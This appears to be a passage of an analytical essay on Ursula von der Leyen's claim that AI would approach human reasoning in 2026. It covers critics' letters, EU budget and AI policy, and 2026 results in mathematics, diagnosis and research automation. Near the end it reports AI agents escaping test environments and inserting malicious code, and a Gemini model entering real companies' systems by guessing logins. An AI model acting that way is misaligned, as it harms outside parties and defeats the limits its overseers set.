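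The demand for proof is less odd given some of the signatories' earlier work. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest, Ronald de Haan (who also signed the letter) and three co-authors published what they presented as a proof that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. Roughly, they imagined a method that could always use plentiful examples of human behaviour to produce, in a reasonable time, a program that imitates it better than chance. Such a method could also solve problems that most computer scientists believe no fast method can solve.

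The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, and real learning systems are built to exploit some kinds of structure better than others, so a result about data in general may not apply to them. This objection seems right. Even a sound proof would count only against AI that behaves like a person in all areas. It would not affect the weak reading of the claim, because AI can do well on many reasoning tasks without imitating people.

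Mathematicians later made a similar but more careful argument. In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which Mind Matters quotes, they warned governments that AI developers have "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. They also said it was a mistake to treat success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. More than 150 professors backed the declaration at first, and Leiden University (2026) later counted over 2,300 signatories.

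The mistake they described is the step from the weak reading to the strong one. A reader can check whether a company's announcement makes that step. The letter to von der Leyen, by contrast, identifies the speakers' motives but doesn't explain what is wrong with their reasoning.

Some readers saw nothing wrong with the claim. In a Hacker News discussion of the letter, one commenter asked whether passing university and law-school admission tests and helping the mathematician Terence Tao with research was "not proof enough". These achievements are good evidence for the weak reading of the claim. The mathematicians' objection applies to the strong reading, because a system can pass all of those tests and still fail at ordinary work that no one has thought to test.

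### Credibility, the bubble and the regulators

The signatories wrote that the claim "undermines Europe's credibility as a reliable and trusted source of scientific knowledge", but they offered no evidence that people would trust the EU less because of it. Reuters had repeated the two sentences in May without questioning them. The forecast became embarrassing once the Commission had said where it came from, so the weak sourcing probably did more harm than the predicted date. If so, better scientific advice would repair more of the damage than a retraction, which would not show that anyone would check the next forecast.

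One commenter on Hacker News countered that European leaders would lose more credibility by listening to AI sceptics, whom the commenter compared to people who doubt vaccines or evolution. The comparison is a bad one because enormous bodies of evidence have settled that vaccines work and species evolve. The international report that Bengio led had made clear that no comparable evidence settled when AI would approach human reasoning.

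The letter also blames "baseless AI hype" for contributing to a speculative bubble. But investors can pay far too much for a technology that works, as they did with British railways in the 1840s and internet companies in the late 1990s. AI could therefore approach human reasoning during a bubble, and a crash would not show that it had failed to. Von der Leyen's two sentences at a budget conference are also unlikely to have moved Nvidia's share price.

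The worry makes more sense when applied to public money. Another commenter pointed out that bicycles beat walking in many ways, but said this was no reason to gamble the economies of whole continents on bicycle factories. Even if von der Leyen was right about AI, the EU could still have spent too much on it or bought the wrong things. Shrishak and Birhane addressed EU spending separately.

The signatories' best point about consequences is that the claim could make it harder for the Commission's own staff to challenge AI suppliers. As CADE Project notes, the Commission both regulates and buys AI systems, so its officials have to judge what suppliers tell them. If a company assures an official that its next model will reason almost as well as a person, the official may have good grounds for doubt. But disputing the assurance would now mean contradicting the President, who has told a public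 audience that the Commission expects exactly this.

But belief in very capable AI does not always help the companies. An official who enforces safety rules has reason to examine a model more closely if they think it can reason almost as well as a person, while an official who buys software with the same belief may pay for something that does not work. Buyers therefore have more to lose from overestimating AI, and enforcers from underestimating it. The letter does not distinguish between these jobs. Its premise is a sensible warning, but nobody has made public a case in which Commission staff accepted a supplier's claim because of the speech.

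### Who was qualified to object

Much of the argument on Hacker News was about the signatories. One commenter listed five of them as "the usual types", including a professor of English and a professor of history and anthropology, and admitted picking them selectively. A user called Lapra answered with 15 others, most of whom work on AI, computing or cognitive science. Together, the two lists cover 20 of the first 73 names. Because each side chose names that suited it, the lists show that the group was mixed but not what fields most signatories worked in.

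How much the signatories' fields matter depends on the part of the letter. Calling the forecast inaccurate requires knowing what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, and a professor of English has no special expertise in that. But anyone with research training can see that interviews with three executives are not a scientific literature, and sociologists are better placed than most engineers to say how hype affects public institutions.

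Engineers who build AI models know a lot about what the models do, but cognitive scientists know more about human reasoning. Neither group has a proven ability to forecast when AI will approach human reasoning, and Grace and colleagues warned of this limitation in the AI researchers they surveyed.

Lapra added that the people on this list stand to gain from hype about AI, so signing against their own interests would make them more believable. That is partly true, since excitement about a field tends to bring it money and students, but a scholar can also build a reputation on criticising it. Critics replied by objecting to the signatories' politics. They noted that Guest and Birhane had co-written a paper called "Towards decolonising computational sciences", and concluded that they belonged to an ideological camp.

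The critics dismissed the signatories' statements as products of ideology, just as the letter had dismissed the executives' statements. If ideology is enough reason to set aside Amodei's claims, the same should apply to Guest's. It would be better to treat a strong prior commitment on either side as a reason to look harder at the evidence. However, Amodei and Altman were raising billions of dollars on expectations about AI, and no signatory had a comparable financial stake in a retraction.

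### Objecting without a forecast

In their letter, the scientists criticised the sourcing of von der Leyen's date but did not propose another. Some readers saw this as a weakness, and one asked whether impartial scientists "know the date any better". The surveys suggest they don't, since respondents' estimates ranged over decades and changed with the wording of the question.

However, this is a reason for impartial advice. An honest adviser would have told von der Leyen that nobody knew when AI would approach human reasoning, roughly how wide the range of possible dates was, and which parts of it were more likely. A speechwriter could have fitted that into one sentence. The signatories didn't need to provide a forecast as long as they were arguing that the Commission had not researched its claim properly, just as an auditor can reject a company's accounts without drawing up new ones.

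By calling the claim "inaccurate", the signatories committed themselves to more than that. They did so on 10 November 2025, almost 14 months before the end of 2026, so they were in effect making their own forecast. According to CADE Project's summary, they said no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. This was fair for the strong reading but not for the weak one, given AI's gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad and METR's trend. The signatories did not specify how close "nearing" had to be, and von der Leyen had not specified what she meant by "approach" either.

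The summary that saubeidl posted goes further and attributes to the scientists a consensus that AI is unlikely to match people before 2050. No such consensus existed, and respondents to the largest survey of AI researchers had given a 50% chance of a harder milestone by 2047.

### The spokesperson's defence

A Commission spokesperson responded in a statement reported by RTÉ, saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, that progress was moving faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that planning should stay flexible instead of being "locked to forecasts made five or ten years ago". The statement was made in November 2025, so "next year" meant 2026, the same year von der Leyen had referred to in her speech.

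On the weak reading, the spokesperson's denial that von der Leyen had predicted human-level AI is accurate, because she said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning. The denial is also consistent with her forecast, since AI could come close to people on many reasoning tasks in 2026 without being human-level. But on this reading the spokesperson was mainly answering the headlines. The signatories had quoted her exact words and fairly paraphrased them as saying that AI was "nearing" human reasoning, so denying that she had predicted something stronger does not answer them.

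On the strong reading, the spokesperson's denial contradicts the speech. AI that is close to people across the whole range of reasoning, and as reliable, is human-level AI or something very like it, and "Now we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction. If von der Leyen meant this, the spokesperson withdrew her prediction without acknowledging that she had made one.

The denial therefore holds only if the Commission meant the weak reading all along. But that weakens the spokesperson's second point, because the older forecasts that come anywhere near 2050 were about something closer to the strong reading. The Commission can say that progress had overtaken those forecasts only if its own claim was about the same event.

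The point about faster progress is still true, and the Commission could easily have defended it. The spokesperson could have cited the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of researchers and said that the President had overstated a real change.

The point about flexible planning fits the speech best, because von der Leyen brought up AI to argue for flexibility. The spokesperson added that "responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios". That describes von der Leyen's advice about money well, but her remark about AI gave only one scenario and one date.

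The reported statement does not address the sources. The spokesperson did not argue that the executives were reliable, point to Bengio, or offer to take independent advice next time, although two of the letter's three requests were about that.

### What followed the letter

By early December 2026, nearly 13 months after the letter, no retraction, correction or formal reply had become public. The Commission may have replied privately, since its code of good administrative behaviour tells staff to answer letters within 15 working days. But ICCL had published the disclosure and would probably have published a reply too. The spokesperson's statement remains the closest thing to a correction.

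The Commission's record on impartial evidence is more mixed. It now has a scientific panel on AI and publishes the members' biographies and declarations of interest. The AI Act had already provided for the panel, so creating it was not a concession to the signatories. More than a year before the letter, ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) had urged the Commission to vet the candidates carefully. ICCL wrote that AI companies had invested heavily in "capturing academia" and that only a panel with no conflicts of interest would be impartial.

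That is a stricter test than holding a university post, and it helps explain what the signatories were asking for. It also means fewer experts qualify, because many of the people who know most about the newest models have worked for the companies that make them or accepted money from them. Bengio is on the panel, so the Commission can formally consult the one person on its 2025 list whom the signatories did not accuse of marketing.

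The argument about who advises the President continued outside the panel. The 2025 signatories had objected to the Commission quoting businesspeople, and in June 2026 a group of organisations objected to it appointing one. They asked the President to dismiss Jim Hagemann Snabe, the Commission's envoy for industrial AI, who has chaired the supervisory board of the engineering company Siemens. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) sets out their case that he had a conflict of interest no safeguard could remove.

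Von der Leyen has continued to cite the heads of AI companies. In her annual State of the Union address on 16 September 2026, she told the European Parliament that the chief executives of the most advanced companies "have told us that it is time to slow down" on AI that improves itself. If the people developing the technology were of that view, she said, "then we should be too". The quotations come from *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026), which traces her phrase "pace the frontier" to an essay that Amodei had published four days before the speech.

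This time she openly made the inference that the signatories had criticised, from what the executives believe to what the EU should believe. The openness was an improvement in one respect, because listeners in September 2026 knew that the chief executives were the source and could discount their view accordingly, whereas her audience in May 2025 could not tell where the forecast came from.

A call to slow down is also harder to dismiss as marketing than a promise of rapid progress, because a company that slows down gives up some sales. It still involves some self-interest, though. Amodei was asking for an exemption from US competition law so that rival laboratories could coordinate, and companies already in the lead could benefit from an agreed pace. The executives also disagreed. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei, but Stanciuc reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had taken the opposite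 position the day before the address.

The plans that accompanied the address come closer to meeting the letter's request for diligent evaluation. According to the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the EU will bring the main laboratories together and keep working with partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) names Canada and the United Kingdom among those partners. Such testing would let officials compare a company's statements with what its models do. Nobody appears to have done this for the two sentences in the budget speech.

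## What the claim changed in EU policy

The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen worried that forecasts like hers would affect how the EU regulates and funds AI. To show that her claim had this effect, a critic would need to find a decision that the Commission made after 20 May 2025 and probably would not have made without it. Most of the decisions critics have cited began earlier or have other causes that adequately explain them.

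### The budget proposal of July 2025

Von der Leyen had made the claim to argue for a different kind of long-term budget, so the Commission's proposal for 2028 to 2034 is the obvious place to look for its influence. *Statement by President von der Leyen on the next long-term EU budget*, delivered when she presented the proposal eight weeks later, again called for more flexibility but did not mention AI. She repeated that 90% of the current budget was fixed, and her examples of unforeseen events were the pandemic, the energy crisis and Russia's war against Ukraine. She also said that nobody could foresee what 2033 or 2034 would look like, the same point she had used the AI forecast to support in May.

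The proposal came with many legal texts and supporting papers. If one of them repeats the forecast, that would show that other officials found the claim useful, but not that any of the proposed sums depend on it.

Most of the flexibility in the proposal is for emergencies. The largest item, a crisis mechanism, would let the EU raise up to almost €400 billion that it could not use in normal times. Von der Leyen also proposed to triple the Solidarity Fund, which helps countries after natural disasters, her other example in May. An unexpected advance in AI seems unlikely to trigger either of these. The plan to merge many small funds into a few big ones would help more, because the EU could then move money between technologies as they develop.

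Most of the money for AI would come from a European Competitiveness Fund of close to €410 billion, which would raise investment in digital technology to five times its previous level. This increase was proposed after the claim, so the claim could in principle have influenced it. But digital technology did not get special treatment, since von der Leyen also proposed five times as much for defence and space and for energy infrastructure, and six times as much for clean technology and related fields. She called the fund an answer to Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, two former Italian prime ministers who had written reports on the EU economy in 2024, and she had promised such a fund in July of that year.

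EU leaders had not agreed on the budget by early December 2026, so the proposal had not yet changed EU spending.

### The AI Continent Action Plan

Six weeks before the speech, the Commission had published a bolder expectation than von der Leyen's claim. On 9 April 2025 it adopted the AI Continent Action Plan (in German, *Aktionsplan für den KI-Kontinent*), a strategy for making the EU a leader in developing and using AI. In it, the Commission wrote that it expected the next generation of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence", which it described as AI that can handle highly complex and diverse tasks and match human capabilities.

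The speech therefore cannot have caused the April plan, but the plan may help explain the speech, particularly von der Leyen's change from "some expect" in Paris to "we expect" in May. The plan's English text uses "expected" without naming who expects it. By May the commissioners had adopted a text containing much the same expectation, so her "we" had a basis in Commission policy.

The plan gives no year, but "next generation" suggests a fairly short wait. A speechwriter who remembered von der Leyen's Paris remark about how quickly new generations were appearing could have arrived at 2026 without reading Amodei. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the explanation is at least as simple as one involving the four people named in the disclosure.

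However, the plan would have been a poor source to give ICCL, because its sentence about AGI has no supporting footnote, though its count of 6,800 AI start-ups in the EU has one.

That sentence, an unsourced forecast, helped to justify a large investment. It appears in the Commission's case for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. The Commission argued that models had moved from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents, that this trend would continue towards AGI, and that Europe needed far more computing power to keep up. The best supercomputers in its existing programme had up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, while a gigafactory would have more than 100,000.

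Another justification was that the Commission wanted to depend less on foreign technology, and it cited the pandemic and recent geopolitics as reasons. It had already announced the gigafactories in January 2025, in an economic strategy called the Competitiveness Compass. The plan traces its overall vision to the Paris speech, where von der Leyen launched InvestAI, an initiative to mobilise €200 billion for AI. Since the phrase "some expect" comes from the same speech, the plan and the claim most likely both came from a belief that was common in the Commission by February.

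According to the plan, investment in supercomputers and "AI factories", the smaller centres that came before gigafactories, was also to reach €10 billion between 2021 and 2027. The EU shares these costs with member states and private partners. The EU found this money even though the people who planned that period's budget had not foreseen the AI boom, which suggests that its budgets were less rigid than von der Leyen's complaint implied.

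### Is speculation steering policy?

Shrishak and Birhane argued a week after the letter that the Commission was making AI policy by speculation, at the public's expense. They quoted the AGI sentence from the Action Plan as evidence that technology executives' ideas had entered official policy. They are right that the sentence is speculative and that its inclusion in an official plan matters. But the plan predates von der Leyen's speech, so the sentence supports a complaint about the Commission's thinking in general, not about the speech's effect.

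Shrishak and Birhane also cite the Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which promoted an "AI first" policy under which organisations consider AI "as a potential solution" whenever they make strategic or policy decisions. They write that this imposes AI on people "regardless of merit". That seems too strong, because an organisation can consider AI and reject it, although a slogan like "AI first" makes rejection harder. The strategy came after the claim, but the Commission had already announced it in the April plan. And a hospital deciding whether to use AI to read scans needs to know how well current tools work, not when AI will approach human reasoning.

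They also give several figures for the cost of speculation. The smallest is about €7 million for GPT@EC, the Commission's internal AI tool. Spread over three years and a staff of roughly 30,000, that is less than €80 per person per year, an ordinary price for office software. The tool would pay for itself if it saved each official just a few hours a year.

GPT@EC runs on cloud contracts for which the Commission paid Amazon Web Services and Microsoft nearly €200 million between 2020 and 2024. All of this spending came before the claim, and nearly three of the five years came before ChatGPT's release. Cloud contracts also cover storage, databases and websites. Shrishak and Birhane do not say that the whole sum went on AI, but readers of their article, which is about AI hype, could easily assume it did. The figure is better evidence of the Commission's dependence on American suppliers than of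 its spending on AI.

The EU aims to triple its data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Expectations about AI clearly matter here, since services such as email would not justify such an expansion. If those expectations are wrong, Europe could be left with expensive buildings and a strained electricity grid. Shrishak and Birhane use Ireland to show what this might mean. Data centres used 22% of the country's electricity in 2024, and 48% in the Dublin and Meath area in 2023. Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency has warned that the country is not on track to meet its 2030 emissions target.

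These numbers are a good warning about the downsides of expansion, but none of them measures harm caused by the claim. They describe data centres that companies had already built, many of them before the AI boom, and the tripling target dates from the April plan. The Commission has since turned that target into a proposed law, the Cloud and AI Development Act.

Shrishak and Birhane could answer that this test is too narrow. If executives' forecasts reach the Commission through meetings, news reports and speeches over several years, they may have shaped all of its policies even though no single sentence caused any of them. On this view, von der Leyen's claim reflects the forecasts' influence rather than being the cause of the policies. That is plausible, and the disclosure supports it, because the Commission named three executives when ICCL asked for its sources. But Shrishak and Birhane would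 still need to explain what the EU would have done with a more cautious forecast. Governments that care about industrial independence might well have wanted more computing power anyway.

### Who supplies the knowledge

In *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation* (2026), Hannah Ruschemeier, a professor of public law at the University of Osnabrück, gives a more developed account of how companies influence regulators. She calls this influence "epistemic capture". In ordinary regulatory capture, an industry wins over the officials who are supposed to control it, for instance through lobbying, whereas in epistemic capture the officials depend on the industry for the knowledge they need to regulate it.

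Ruschemeier argues that lawmakers, who want scientific expertise on subjects they find technical, end up seeing AI largely as the companies that build it do, even if nobody has lied to them. Only a handful of companies can afford to build the largest AI models, so those companies know the most about them. They also publish a great deal of research, including work on ethics and the social effects of their own products, and universities and smaller firms cannot keep up. As an example of the limits on corporate research, Ruschemeier cites Timnit Gebru, who left Google after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models.

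Ruschemeier sees the effects in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025, nine days after the scientists' letter. The package would add an exception to the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, allowing developers to use sensitive personal data, such as health records, to develop and operate AI systems. It would also delay the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until the end of 2027, and for some systems until 2028.

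The delay has a more mundane cause, which Ruschemeier also describes. Companies were supposed to show compliance with these rules by following technical standards, but the private bodies writing them missed their deadline of 31 August 2025. The Omnibus is also part of a much wider effort to cut regulation. By August 2026 the Commission had proposed 12 such packages, aiming to reduce companies' administrative burden by 25%. Because the Commission was simplifying rules for all kinds of companies, it would probably have looked at AI rules too, whatever it believed about AI's future.

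The data exception is better evidence for Ruschemeier's view, because it favours AI over other technologies. Ruschemeier objects that a system for making deepfakes might benefit from the exception, while a conventional algorithm for life-saving medical research would still need strict consent. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast, since the GDPR already allows some research on sensitive data without consent. But it is still reasonable to ask why a use of health records that is safe enough for AI would not be safe enough for an ordinary statistical program.

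Ruschemeier does not mention von der Leyen's claim, and acknowledges that geopolitics, changing political majorities and economic trends also contributed to the push to deregulate. The disclosure may illustrate epistemic capture better than the Omnibus does, because it required the Commission to give the basis for a claim about AI, and the Commission named mostly company heads.

It is also unclear why the claim would lead to weaker rules, since belief in very capable AI is just as good a reason for stricter ones. Because the same forecast could support either, it is harder to trace any policy back to von der Leyen's claim.

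### The case for preparing

People who think the claim was badly sourced can still believe that the EU should prepare for fast progress. Negele and colleagues argue for such preparation in their report on Europe and AGI, published in December 2025 and reissued with the same content in May 2026. They cite the claim alongside the AGI sentence from the Action Plan and conclude that the assumption that AGI may arrive soon is "increasingly taking hold" among governments, industry and experts.

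The two quotations are weaker evidence of a trend than they look, because they come from the same institution, six weeks apart. To estimate when AGI will arrive, Negele and colleagues reviewed surveys, forecasts and models, and looked for shortages of computing power, data or new methods that could stop progress. Their dates therefore do not depend on von der Leyen's speech.

They argue that AGI is plausible enough in the near term for Europe to treat it as a serious planning scenario. Suppose that preparing costs c, and that it would prevent a loss of L if fast progress happened, which has probability p. Preparing is then worthwhile if:

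p × L > c

Even a low probability of fast AI progress is enough to justify a precaution that costs little and could prevent a very large loss. Negele and colleagues recommend that the Commission President order an "AGI Preparedness Report", modelled on Draghi's report on the economy. Such a report might cost a few million euros, and a mistake about AGI could cost many billions, so even a 1% chance of fast progress would justify it. Gigafactories need a much higher probability. If they cost €20 billion and would bring benefits of €100 billion with fast progress and nothing without it (both benefit figures are invented), the chance of fast progress would have to be above 20% to justify building them. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so a centre that opens too early may have to buy them twice.

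Much of the disagreement between Negele and colleagues and the critics stems from this difference in cost. Shrishak and Birhane object mainly to large spending based on a guess, and that objection does not apply to a study of what Europe would do if AI advanced quickly. The two sides do disagree about computing power. Negele and colleagues consider it a weakness that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, while Shrishak and Birhane worry about the electricity that more infrastructure would use.

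Negele and colleagues also provide the best evidence that the claim changed little. They concluded that Europe was not adequately prepared for AGI, that its institutions had limited awareness of progress at the frontier, and that existing EU strategies did not fit together well enough to deal with AGI. If the Commission had expected AI to come close to people across the whole range of reasoning by the end of 2026, it should have been making urgent plans in 2025 for jobs, schools and security. Its main AI policies instead covered computing centres, data, skills and wider use of AI in business. These make sense for a government that thinks AI is an important industry, but they would be an odd response to the strong reading of the claim.

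### From "produce and deploy" to "pace the frontier"

In the months after the claim, von der Leyen mostly spoke of AI as something Europe had to build. In her State of the Union speech in September 2025, she called European AI "crucial for our independence", according to heise online's *Resilience 2.0*. She took the same line on 27 August 2026, when she told French business leaders that AI was "an economic and technological battle" (von der Leyen 2026, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the annual conference*). She described the EU's strategy as "produce and deploy" and said that Europe must control the main elements of AI, from computing power to state-of-the-art models. The Commission was mobilising €20 billion for gigafactories, and its first call had brought in 77 proposals from 16 member states. She did not suggest that anyone should slow down, and she did not return to her forecast,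 although the year she had named was almost two thirds over.

Twenty days later, in the State of the Union address of 16 September, she called for Europe to "pace the frontier". Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech*, report that she also said Europe need not develop frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. They call this a major shift from 2025. Her position also differs from the August speech, which included state-of-the-art models among the things Europe must control.

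The two speeches are, however, consistent on deployment. The European Commission promised new initiatives in November for industrial AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, and defence and space. Wanting a few laboratories to slow down is compatible with wanting hospitals and factories to adopt existing AI.

Von der Leyen's sources again included company leaders, and this time she acknowledged it. Amodei is the most likely source of the year 2026 in her claim, and Stanciuc noted that he had also coined the phrase "pace the frontier". Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, complained to Soares and Jahangir that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric "almost wholesale".

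But she also cited actual events, which she had not done for the claim. She pointed to AI agents that had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code, and to developers' concerns after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. She warned that AI could enable hacking "on a level we never thought possible". Other people can investigate an incident, so it is better evidence than a forecast.

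*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that on 18 September, two days after the address, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed login details that it took to be part of the test. The disclosure came too late for von der Leyen to have relied on it, but it was further evidence of the kind of event she had described.

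The companies themselves reported many of these incidents, so the Commission still depended on them for its facts, much as Ruschemeier describes. These admissions are more believable than forecasts because they are embarrassing and may bring lawsuits, but companies can still choose what to admit.

The plans von der Leyen announced also left much of the initiative with the companies. She said she would invite "the main frontier labs" to discuss how the EU could support "ongoing industry efforts", according to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). Stanciuc notes that she gave no date for the meeting and named no company. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided, and that sceptics pointed out that most leading AI developers are outside Europe.

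That limits what the EU can do, but developers that want to sell their models in Europe still have to follow the AI Act. Von der Leyen called the Act "a crucial piece" of the guardrails. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, found this ironic because the Commission was loosening its digital rules. Soares reports that legal experts question how far the Act's powers extend when a model leaves a controlled test and reaches real systems.

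Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Soares and Jahangir that several things were still missing, including clear limits on what AI may do and a credible plan for how Europe would respond to a system that nobody could show to be under human control. He also asked for independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, which would let the Commission learn what they can do without relying on a chief executive's claims.

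## Whether AI approached human reasoning in 2026

The year that von der Leyen named was almost over by early December 2026. She was right by a comfortable margin if she meant that AI would come close to people on many reasoning tasks. If she meant that it would come close across the whole range of reasoning and be as reliable as people, she was wrong, though by less than a sceptic in May 2025 had reason to expect.

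### Proofs that nobody had found

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence for the weak reading, because a proof is valid or invalid regardless of who promotes it. Developers also published many of the year's proofs in Lean, a programming language in which the computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones.

The most famous result concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions worth $1 million each, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. Conover (2026) reported in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that OpenAI put thousands of AI agents on the question. In September, OpenAI published the agents' proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the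 prize rules allow.

In November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster proved the same thing without the force, with heavy use of AI. Terence Tao (2026) outlines the strategy in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. A computer first builds a flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales but only nearly satisfies the equations. The proof then has to show that an exact solution exists close to this approximation, by bounding the errors so tightly that none can grow and prevent the blowup. Mathematicians had expected this approach to work, but nobody had completed it.

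OpenAI's September proof caused some controversy, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) noted. At about the same time, Alpöge and Buckmaster released proofs of blowup with a smooth outside force for several related equations. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that external events forced them to release the proofs far earlier than planned. Their method, which came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, adds a small, fast ripple to an existing flow. The larger flow amplifies the ripple exponentially but is barely affected by it until just before the blowup, when the ripple dominates. The process then repeats with a smaller ripple. AI contributed a good deal to Alpöge and Buckmaster's arguments, but the strategy came from people, so this work is better evidence that AI can carry out a strategy than that it can find one.

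In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected that AI would not solve a long-standing problem of this kind until 2050, but it did so in 2026. Von der Leyen gave the same two years in her claim, so she was almost exactly right for this one task.

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, published on 26 October, needed more invention. The conjecture, from 1991, is roughly that waves can focus very sharply but only briefly, so the focusing at a typical moment is much milder than at the worst one. People had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. OpenAI's model proved it in every dimension, and the key was a new auxiliary equation that the model constructed, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room it takes to turn a needle in every direction. People had settled that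 conjecture in three dimensions only the year before.

OpenAI disproved the exponential time hypothesis in the same announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The hypothesis is a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. Most specialists had believed it and hundreds of papers had assumed it, so a system that could only repeat expert opinion would not have disproved it.

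Anthropic's result of 2 December is the easiest to follow as a piece of reasoning. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every linear transformation maps some line into itself. Mathematicians call such a line an invariant subspace and use it to break complicated transformations into simple ones. For decades they did not know whether every bounded linear operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional setting of quantum physics, maps some closed subspace, other than the trivial cases of zero and the whole space, into itself.

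*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes how an internal version of Anthropic's Claude found that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. The model built an operator as the limit of simpler ones that act on larger and larger finite blocks. It then supposed that an invariant subspace existed and derived a contradiction. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI that answered an easier question. OpenAI's construction kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. Any such projection picks out a subspace that the operator maps into itself, so OpenAI's operator was bound to have an invariant subspace, which Claude's had to avoid. Claude instead linked copies of one block through small perturbations, and it had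 a proof by 14 November.

Research mathematicians routinely take a method that works for an easier problem, find the part that blocks the harder one, and replace it. Good mathematicians had gone wrong on this problem. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that the answer was yes, then withdrew it when a gap appeared. Per Enflo, who had helped to settle the question for a broader class of spaces, also argued in 2023 that the answer was yes.

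Matemáticas y sus fronteras warned that no machine checks whether a theorem in Lean means the same as the theorem in the paper. The worry was fair, but Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) addresses most of it. The auditors unpacked the formal definitions, confirmed that they describe Hilbert space, and reran the proof in three separate checkers.

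AI still fails at most open problems. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 of them and on 6 October released results on 372, or 9%. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI counted 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three and repaired 14. Nobody had solved these problems before, so 9% is still a remarkable rate. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

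### Diagnosing a patient one question at a time

Doctors need a different kind of reasoning from mathematicians, because their evidence is incomplete and they have to decide what to find out next. Microsoft reported a test of this reasoning in a preprint in June 2025, a month after the speech. Its AI system, MAI-DxO, and a group of physicians each had to diagnose cases from the New England Journal of Medicine by asking questions and ordering tests. This is harder than answering an exam question, which lists the relevant facts and leaves out most of the irrelevant ones. MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, and the physicians diagnosed 20% correctly.

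However, the physicians had to work without outside resources, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in a hospital. Journals also select unusual cases, which many doctors would normally refer to a specialist.

Simulated patients do not get frightened, forget symptoms or deteriorate while the doctor thinks, so a hospital would need trials with real patients before relying on MAI-DxO. But von der Leyen's claim was about reasoning, and working from scattered findings to a diagnosis is a good example of it.

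### Work that no computer can mark

Impressive results like these cannot establish the strong reading, which also requires AI to be reliable. Most useful reasoning takes many steps, and small errors add up. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each step right (an invented figure), and the slips were independent, it would get five steps in a row right only 86% of the time:

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

The AI would have little better than an even chance of completing 20 steps correctly, unless it noticed and fixed its mistakes. People also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with a competent person doing the same job.

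OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 18 November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These averages combine very different kinds of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) described the lower figure as agents stumbling on core software engineering. This weakness is surprising given how good AI has become at programming.

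Staff presumably give agents tasks they think the agents might manage, so 46% probably overstates what agents could do across all of OpenAI's research. Even so, the share doubled in seven months. By September the company had what it called an automated research intern, which could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said at the time that people still directed the work, choosing the priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue.

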